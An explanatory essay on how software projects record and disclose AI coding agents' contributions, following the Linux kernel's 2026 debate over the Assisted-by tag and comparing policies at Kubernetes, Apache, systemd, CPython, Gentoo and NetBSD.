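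Many projects require a second person to approve a change. If Ana asks Copilot for the leap-year fix, the pull request comes from Copilot's bot account. If the rule only stopped the pull request's author from approving it, Ana could approve it without a second person looking at the code, so GitHub also prevents the person who requested the pull request from approving it.

Such a rule depends on knowing who directed the agent, and that may be more than one person. GitHub lets users prompt Copilot in a session someone else started, but the co-author trailer names the person who started the task. Suppose a colleague tells Copilot halfway through Ana's task to accept dates without a year. The trailer would still name only Ana, so a team that relied on it might let the colleague approve a change they had helped to direct. To prevent this, the team would need to know who wrote each prompt.

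If an agent opens a pull request under Ana's login, the pull request names her as its author, so a rule against approving one's own work would also cover the agent's work. But the account name would be misleading if she let an agent review a colleague's pull request through her login. In the Lean mathematics project, agents using developers' accounts wrote almost all of the replies to review comments, and an approval given in the same way would look like a person's judgement.

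Attribution matters to teams that want a person to check an agent's work. Participants in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) were wary of letting AI both write and review a change, because the review might miss errors made in the writing. The practice still seems to be common. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Duma and colleagues, which found that many AI-generated pull requests received no review and that automated agents did a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. The people involved often steered the agent rather than reviewing its code independently.

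Reviewers also want to know who is responsible for the change. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 29.3% of respondents named unclear ownership as a reason to stop reviewing an AI's pull request, twice the share who named it for a person's pull request. Respondents were no more interested in a named maintainer for AI work than for human work, but 33.9% wanted an explicit statement that someone could explain and maintain the change, compared with 16.3% for human work. Copilot's co-author trailer includes a name but no such statement.

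### Tracing a fault after release

Suppose a customer reports a year later that the invoicing program accepts 29 February 2027, a date that doesn't exist. Git can show which commit last changed the relevant line. By then, the attribution in that commit may be the only remaining record of an agent's involvement, especially if the project has moved to another platform.

In *How and why I attribute LLM-derived code*, the developer Jamie Tanna argues for recording AI use in commits rather than only in pull requests, because a project that moves away from GitHub, such as the programming language Zig, would leave behind any information stored in its pull requests. Tanna first marked AI-written code with comments beside it, but found them hard to keep accurate as the code changed. Tanna now names the model in a co-author trailer and uses its email address to indicate the tool or provider.

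One of Tanna's projects squashes each pull request into a single commit, so the attribution for even a small AI contribution applies to the whole commit. Tanna therefore sees an advantage in keeping changes small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the origin of the smallest unit of code whose record will survive the project's workflow. It also argues that lasting records help people investigating an incident reconstruct what happened.

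With the session log, Ana could find out whether the agent had misunderstood the calendar rule or followed an unclear prompt. The answer affects what she should do next, because an agent that had misunderstood the rule might have made the same mistake elsewhere in that run, perhaps in the code that calculates payment deadlines.

The session link can help her find those places even if the log no longer exists. All the commits from one run normally carry the same address, so she can search the history for it:

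```
git log --grep="<address of the session>"
```

Searching for a session link finds only the commits that kept it, and a squash merge may have removed it from some. A co-author trailer would be much less useful for finding the commits from one run, because searching for the agent's name would return its work from every run.

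## What do software projects require, and who answers for the change?

If Ana's program accepts 29 February 2027 as a valid date, somebody has to explain the mistake and fix it. Many open-source projects establish who is responsible by asking contributors to include an explicit statement with each change. The Linux kernel's developers argue about such rules on public mailing lists. In 2026 they adopted a tag for AI-assisted changes, simplified it and then dropped it.

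### What a sign-off certifies

The Signed-off-by line refers to the *Developer Certificate of Origin* (DCO), a short text that the kernel project introduced in 2004, after a company called SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. People who add the line certify that at least one of these statements is true:

1. They created the change, in whole or in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
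2. They based it on earlier work that, as far as they know, has a suitable open-source licence, and that licence lets them submit the result.
3. They received it from another person who certified one of these statements, and they haven't modified it.

They also accept that the project is public and that the record of their contribution, including their name, may be kept and passed on indefinitely.

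The certificate covers only the right to submit code, so a contributor who signs off on a change that doesn't work has not certified anything false.

An agent's work fits the three statements awkwardly. Ana can't use the third, because the agent isn't a person and can't certify anything. The first requires her to have created the fix at least in part, and she typed only one sentence. She also has no practical way to check whether the model reproduced someone else's code from its training data.

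### The kernel's rules for AI assistants

According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the kernel's policy began at a maintainers' meeting in late 2025. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, wanted a written consensus. The maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch (a proposed change, usually sent by email) and that contributors should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down but did not promise to enforce it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, doubted that disclosure needed its own tag.

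The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, released with Linux 7.0, forbids AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

These duties go further than the DCO, which doesn't mention reviewing the code. They also make Ana responsible for the whole fix, however much she contributed to it. The text of her commit would be the same whether she added the sign-off herself after reading the change, as the kernel's rule requires, or the agent typed it, which breaks the rule.

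The original rules also called for a tag naming the agent, the model version and any specialised analysis tools. For a patch made with Claude and two programs that analyse C code, the last lines of the message might be:

```
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

The tag records which software helped, and the person who signs off answers for the patch. Contributors were not supposed to list ordinary tools such as editors and compilers.

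The kernel's main guide for contributors didn't mention the tag at first. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, added a short passage warning that leaving out the tag could impede a patch's acceptance. He explained in *docs: add an Assisted-by mention to submitting-patches.rst* that he hoped a few more contributors would see it.

The Linux kernel's companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, covers any tool that creates a meaningful part of a contribution. It suggests that contributors describe which tools they used, which parts of the contribution the tools affected, and how it was tested. If a few prompts produced most of the code, contributors should include them; if the session was longer, they should summarise the prompts. It exempts trivial help, such as spelling corrections and identifier completion.

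### The dispute of July 2026

Koolstra (2026) reports having set off the argument by following the rules and adding the model's name to some clean-up commits. On 1 July, the kernel developer Christian Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, objected that the kernel's history had become something like free advertising for AI companies. He asked what anyone gained from the names, and proposed replacing them with `Assisted-by: LLM` (large language model), so reviewers would still know to look carefully. He would have preferred to abolish disclosure altogether, since most people outside the core group of developers ignored the rule anyway.

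David Hildenbrand also preferred the shorter tag, but he argued in his reply (2026) that reviewers mainly need to know how much the model did. He suggested adding a comment, with examples ranging from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". He thought that if he had told a model exactly what to type, the tag would be no more useful than one naming his text editor.

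Brauner (2026) answered that nobody could enforce such detail across the whole kernel. He wanted each *subsystem*, a part of the kernel with its own maintainers, to decide what it needed. The memory-management developers could then ask for as much detail as they liked without making work for everyone else.

On 2 July, Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement, arguing that not everyone followed it, that it advertised proprietary products, and that nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, disagreed. He didn't care about the product's name, but he wanted to know when a contributor had used a language model so that he could review the patch accordingly, and he already found the tag useful. He held contributors responsible if they lied when he asked.

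Theodore Ts'o, quoted in Carvalho Chehab (2026), objected to model names because some developers use unreleased models whose names aren't public, so they couldn't fill in the tag completely.

Some of the disagreement was about where to put the information. Laurent Pinchart saw little value in the tag but wanted contributors to disclose AI use somewhere outside the permanent history. Kernel patches sent by email have a place for this:

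```
Accept 29 February in invoice dates

The parser rejected this date in leap years.

Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
---
An agent wrote the fix and one test. I reviewed both
and ran all 42 tests.

 dates.py      | 4 ++--
 test_dates.py | 6 ++++++
```

When a maintainer turns this email into a commit, Git discards the notes below the three dashes. Contributors can also use a *cover letter*, an introductory email for a series of patches. Reviewers see the notes and the cover letter, and both stay in the mailing list's archive, but someone with only a copy of the repository wouldn't find them.

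On 22 July, Corbet (2026) had Brauner's shorter tag ready on a branch but hesitated to apply it without a consensus. He asked the Technical Advisory Board, the elected group of kernel developers where the policy had originated, whether it agreed. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags from patches before applying them, and asked whether the shorter tag would be enough to stop this. Because a maintainer might have removed the tag, its absence didn't prove that the contributor had hidden anything.

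In reply, Konstantin Ryabitsev showed a version he had taught his agent to write:

```
Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]
```

This didn't name a product, and it showed reviewers roughly what the model had done. He didn't ask for it to become the rule, and the shorter tag went into the Linux kernel documentation without these categories.

### How the kernel dropped the tag

The compromise lasted less than three months. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that the maintainers decided at their summit in Prague on 8 October to drop the tag. Levin, who had pushed for the written policy, proposed the patch that made the change.

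According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), Levin's main evidence was that about 10% of the 18,533 non-merge commits for Linux 7.3, up to its seventh test version, carried the tag. Developers believed that AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule and others ignored it on purpose, so maintainers couldn't assume that a commit without the tag was made without AI. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the tag.

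Over 1,800 commits had the tag, so a fair number of contributors were following the rule when the project gave it up. Nobody knows how many of the other 90% of commits involved AI, so the number of people who broke the rule is unknown.

Pinchart still wanted the kernel to state clear expectations about AI use, even if some people would ignore them. Torvalds mocked restrictions on tools by suggesting that the project might as well ban compilers to make developers prove they understood their code. He wanted contributors to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used. This is a good argument against banning AI but a weaker one against disclosure, because contributors can name a tool and still use it.

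Linuxiac cautioned on 16 October that the patch had support but nobody had merged it yet. By early November, the Linux kernel documentation contained no Assisted-by rule, but it still included the ban on sign-offs by agents and the four duties of the human submitter.

Slashdot's headline overstates the change. Linuxiac reports that the patch left alone the separate guidelines on tool-generated content, which still tell contributors to be open about their tools in cover letters and commit messages. Pinchart (2026) had pointed out this guidance in July, when Layton first tried to remove the tag. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes a report from the summit by the Linux news site LWN.net, which says maintainers still want to know how contributors created a patch but don't need the answer in the commit. Kernel contributors are therefore still expected to tell reviewers about AI help, but no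 longer in a standard line that software could search for.

### Other projects' choices

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, separates disclosure from credit more strictly. Contributors must disclose AI help but may not list an AI tool as a co-author or add an Assisted-by trailer, according to an LWN.net summary of the policy that Pinchart quoted in an email reproduced by Maiolino (2026).

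Kubernetes also uses a *contributor licence agreement* (CLA), a contract that people sign before the project accepts their work. A participant in the Python forum thread *Should Claude Code's usage be described in the code/docs somewhere?* understood that Kubernetes would start checking the addresses in co-author lines against its signed agreements. If this second-hand account is right, Claude Code's default co-author line would fail the check, because it contains an Anthropic address and no one has signed the agreement for Claude. Ana would have to amend the commit to remove the line. The check would enforce the ban on AI co-authors, but it couldn't detect AI use in a commit without that line.

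*"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags*, an unofficial draft from the Apache Software Foundation, lets each of the foundation's several hundred open-source projects decide how to credit AI tools. It recommends naming the human as author, citing *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a 2025 US appeals court ruling that only a natural person can be an author under copyright law. It accepts a co-author line for Claude as a record of where the code came from, without any legal claim of authorship, but later advises keeping co-author lines for people and suggests `ai-assisted-by` for tools. The foundation does not require contributors to follow either piece of advice.

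The systemd project, whose software starts and manages services on most Linux systems, treats AI tools like older text-processing programs. Under the policy Brauner quoted during the kernel dispute, contributors must be able to explain their code and act as its full owner, and must not credit AI in a way that suggests ownership. The quoted text doesn't require them to disclose AI use. Contributors who can't show that they understand their code may lose the maintainers' trust and eventually be excluded.

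CPython's developers, who maintain the main implementation of Python, let each contributor decide whether to keep a co-author line. One of them estimated in the forum thread that over 90% of their contributions in the past year had gone through Claude Code. Whether a commit included the line depended on which computer they were using.

Serhiy Storchaka, who had made most of the Claude-marked commits under discussion, said the AI's part in them varied. For one already reported bug, the AI created the whole pull request, and he reviewed the code before allowing the commit and again before allowing the push. He and the AI worked together on other changes for hours or days.

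A few projects restrict the code itself. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024 over copyright, quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS. NetBSD, another operating system, treats AI-generated code as "tainted" and requires prior written approval from its core developers.

| Project | AI help in contributions | Naming the AI in a commit |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel, November 2026 | Allowed, with disclosure expected | No tag required |
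| Kubernetes, as LWN.net summarises it | Allowed, with disclosure required | Forbidden |
| Apache, unofficial draft | Allowed, with disclosure encouraged | Each project chooses |
| systemd, as Brauner quotes it | Allowed, with no disclosure rule | Not as author or co-author |
| CPython | Allowed | Each contributor chooses |
| NetBSD, as It's FOSS reports | Needs written approval | Not described |
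| Gentoo, as It's FOSS reports | Banned | Not applicable |

### Is compulsory disclosure worth having?

Kroah-Hartman originally argued for the tag because it helped him review patches. Reviewers need that information before they accept a patch, so a note below the three dashes is as useful to them as a permanent trailer. It may be more useful, since a sentence such as "the agent wrote the test, and I haven't run it on older versions" shows a reviewer what to check.

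The permanent tag is more useful for later research, such as comparing the faults in AI-assisted code with those in other code. But missing tags can distort the comparison. Suppose that AI helped with 30% of the 18,533 kernel commits and that a tenth of all the commits carry the tag:

```
AI-assisted commits:             5,560
  with the tag:                  1,853
  without the tag:               3,707

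all commits without the tag:    16,680
AI-assisted share of these:      3,707 / 16,680 = 22%
```

If 6% of AI-assisted commits and 3% of other commits later needed a fix, a researcher would find a rate of 6% among tagged commits and about 3.7% among the rest, so the true difference of 3 percentage points would look like 2.3. This assumes that people who leave out the tag write code of the same quality as people who include it. Careful developers may well be more likely both to disclose AI use and to test their code, which could make tagged commits look safer than AI-assisted work is.

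Compulsory disclosure can also put honest contributors at a disadvantage. Under the kernel's guidelines, maintainers may reject a tool-generated contribution outright, ask for extra tests or review it after human-written patches. A contributor who doesn't mention the agent risks none of this unless someone becomes suspicious. On the mailing list of the main Haskell compiler, Moritz (2026) raised a similar problem with a supporter of disclosure. If the project disapproves of AI-written code even when the contributor understands it and meets every other condition, the label marks people for using a method the project doesn't fully accept, as well as recording where the code came from.

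The kernel developers disagreed about whether anyone could enforce the rule. One wrote in the thread on Brauner's patch (2026) that even when the signs of AI use are obvious, a contributor can deny it and nobody can prove otherwise. The developer believed this had already happened in memory management. Software for recognising agents' commits produces too many false alarms to settle such a case.

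Corbet's experience was more encouraging. In his reply to Kroah-Hartman (2026), he said that one of the main reasons for missing tags was that contributors didn't know the rules. When he asked documentation contributors about the source of their work, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and use the tag from then on. The two accounts are compatible, because reminders can work on people who didn't know the rule even if they fail on people who are prepared to lie. But someone has to send the reminders, and Brauner did not want to chase contributors in his subsystems.

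Requiring contributors to understand their code seems easier to enforce, since a maintainer can ask questions and judge the answers. But Corbet's posts on a kernel developers' social network mention stories of contributors who passed a maintainer's questions to a language model and sent back its replies. A maintainer may not be able to detect this, but a poor answer is sufficient reason to reject the patch, whether a person or a model wrote the answer.

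Another objection is that a model's name doesn't let anyone reproduce the work. In a thread started by hughsie on the same network, a developer called ebassi argued that the result would differ even if a reader had access to the same model as it was at the time. That is generally right, and the reader would also need the prompts and everything the agent had read. But if developers discovered that one model often made a certain mistake, they could use its name to find its commits and check those first. The kernel project gave up this option in July, when it replaced the names with "LLM".

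LPAR argues that losing the tag will do more damage. It warns that nobody will be able to tell whether AI introduced a serious defect, and that companies may escape the kernel's licence, the GPL, which requires anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share its source code. According to LPAR, US copyright doesn't protect purely AI-generated material, so the project can't enforce the licence without knowing which parts humans wrote.

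The worry about defects is reasonable, but only for the minority of commits that had the tag. The copyright argument is weaker because the tag never identified which lines were AI-generated. The kernel also has decades of code from before these tools existed, and dropping the tag doesn't affect that code's copyright.

### Responsibility without evidence of the run

Most of these rules make a person responsible for the change, and none requires a session link, a log or a digest of a log. The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content come closest, because they recommend including the prompts. Ana could paste her one-sentence prompt into a cover letter, but a reviewer would have only her account of the run and couldn't tell whether she had left out a second prompt.

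The kernel's instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs focus on evidence others can test. The assistant must try to write a *reproducer*, a program or procedure that triggers the bug, and use it to check the fix. A maintainer can then run the reproducer instead of relying on a log. The assistant must also report anything it couldn't build or test.

The same instructions advise writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model's earlier reasoning is still available there. They don't mention keeping that session for the maintainers, who might also find the reasoning useful.

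In October, for example, Torvalds posted a series of ten patches. According to Slashdot, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and a first version of the documentation under his direction, and he ran the speed measurements himself. Reviewers then found a *race condition*, a fault that depends on the timing of operations running at once. They didn't need a session log to find it, and everyone knew whom to ask about it. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

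That works while the people involved remember the change. A year after Ana signs off on the leap-year fix, she will still be the right person to ask about it, but without the log she might know no more than her colleagues about a choice the agent made on its own.
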